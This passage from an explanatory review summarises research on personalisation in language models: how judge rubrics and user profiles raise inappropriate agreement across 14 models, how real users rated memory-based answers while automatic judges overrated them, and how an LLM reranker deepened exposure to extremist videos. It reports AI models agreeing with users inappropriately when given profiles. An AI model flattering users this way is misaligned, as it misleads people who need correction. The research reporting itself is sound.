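Automatic judges had a small but consistent effect on inappropriate agreement. The researchers chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of judge and 36.9% with the second. One set of grading rules rewarded answers that treated the user "as the authority on their own situation". With 20 randomly chosen values,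 some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it, so the wording of particular rules seems to matter more than kindness in general.

Profiles had a larger effect. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a particular simulated person and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was about the same whether the stakes were medium or high.

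| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.4 points |
| Long personal conversations, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.5 points |

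Someone else's profile made little difference, so the model seems to respond to the profile's content and not just its presence. But personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from a different person, which suggests a personal tone also has some effect.

Since the messages were deliberately tempting and the people were simulated, the 7 points measure how sensitive models are, not how often users encounter the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. The system would then have to recognise such questions, and there is little reason to leave that decision to models, since they have done poorly at deciding when a preference applies.

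### Whether people want their memories used

Language models graded most of the answers in these tests, and most of the users were simulated. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had real people judge answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT. Each of the 87 participants built an editable profile from their ChatGPT history and recent events in their life. A model then answered each question twice, once with nine relevant memories and once with none, and the participant chose the answer they would rather receive.

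The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories. They told it to use them only where they would meaningfully improve the answer (the cautious prompt), where they were relevant and appropriate (the ordinary prompt), or wherever possible (the pushy prompt).

| Prompt | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
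| Cautious | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Pushy | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more strongly the prompt pushed the model to use memory, the less people liked the answers. Even with the cautious prompt, people preferred answers with memory only slightly more often than answers without it. The researchers selected questions where memory substantially changed the answer, so these figures don't measure its effect in ordinary use, where ties would probably be more common.

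The effect of memory also differs greatly between models, which the averages don't show. With the ordinary prompt, people preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%), but clearly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (59.5% against 30.7%). Memory can therefore improve answers, depending on how the model uses it.

Automatic judges overestimated how often people preferred the answer with memory. Where people had a clear preference, they chose that answer 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67.2% of the time, and a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings, chose it 81.1% of the time. A developer who tuned an assistant with either judge would probably make it more personalised than people want.

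The researchers therefore trained a predictor on people's own choices. A language model first compares the two answers on features such as length, headings, and whether personal assumptions are justified. The predictor then combines the comparisons:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k x_k\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the answer with memory, and $x_k$ is how the two answers compare on feature $k$. Training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

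The predictor was right 72.8% of the time for people whose choices it had not learned from, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge. In the quarter of cases where the predictor was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. But the features unrelated to memory reached 67.0% on their own, and adding the memory features contributed the other 5.8 points. The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length. The researchers have not yet used the predictor to train an assistant, and doing so might produce longer answers with more headings as well as more tactful ones.

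### Extreme content in a personalised feed

Someone who gets a vase on a camping list can see what went wrong and ignore the vase. Overusing a preference is harder to notice in a feed, because people don't see the order the items would otherwise have had.

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this on political videos (*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, 2026). They used real news-viewing histories and had a language model reorder the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one being watched. In the basic prompt, they gave the model summaries of up to ten recently watched videos and 30 candidates, and asked it to rank the candidates by how well each matched the person's interests.

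The new order was more personalised, but it also increased exposure to conspiratorial and extremist material for people whose histories already contained some. The model had followed the prompt, since another conspiracy video is a good match for a history of conspiracy videos. The result shows how a feed could deepen an existing interest, but it doesn't show that a feed draws in people who had none.

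A second prompt instructed the model to stay on topic but include a wider range of political views and less extreme or conspiratorial content. This reduced the promotion of extreme videos and made the list more politically diverse, with a modest loss of relevance. The fix is easy to make because it changes only the instructions. But Ghasemian and colleagues also found signs that the models rank videos by patterns in language rather than any real understanding of ideology, so they may misjudge videos that discuss extreme ideas to criticise them.

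Ghasemian and colleagues argue that neither prompt is neutral. The first treats everything a person has watched as something they want more of, and the second reduces fringe political content for everyone, including people who seek it out. A service could let people choose between the two, much as MySky lets them change how much weight constructiveness gets.
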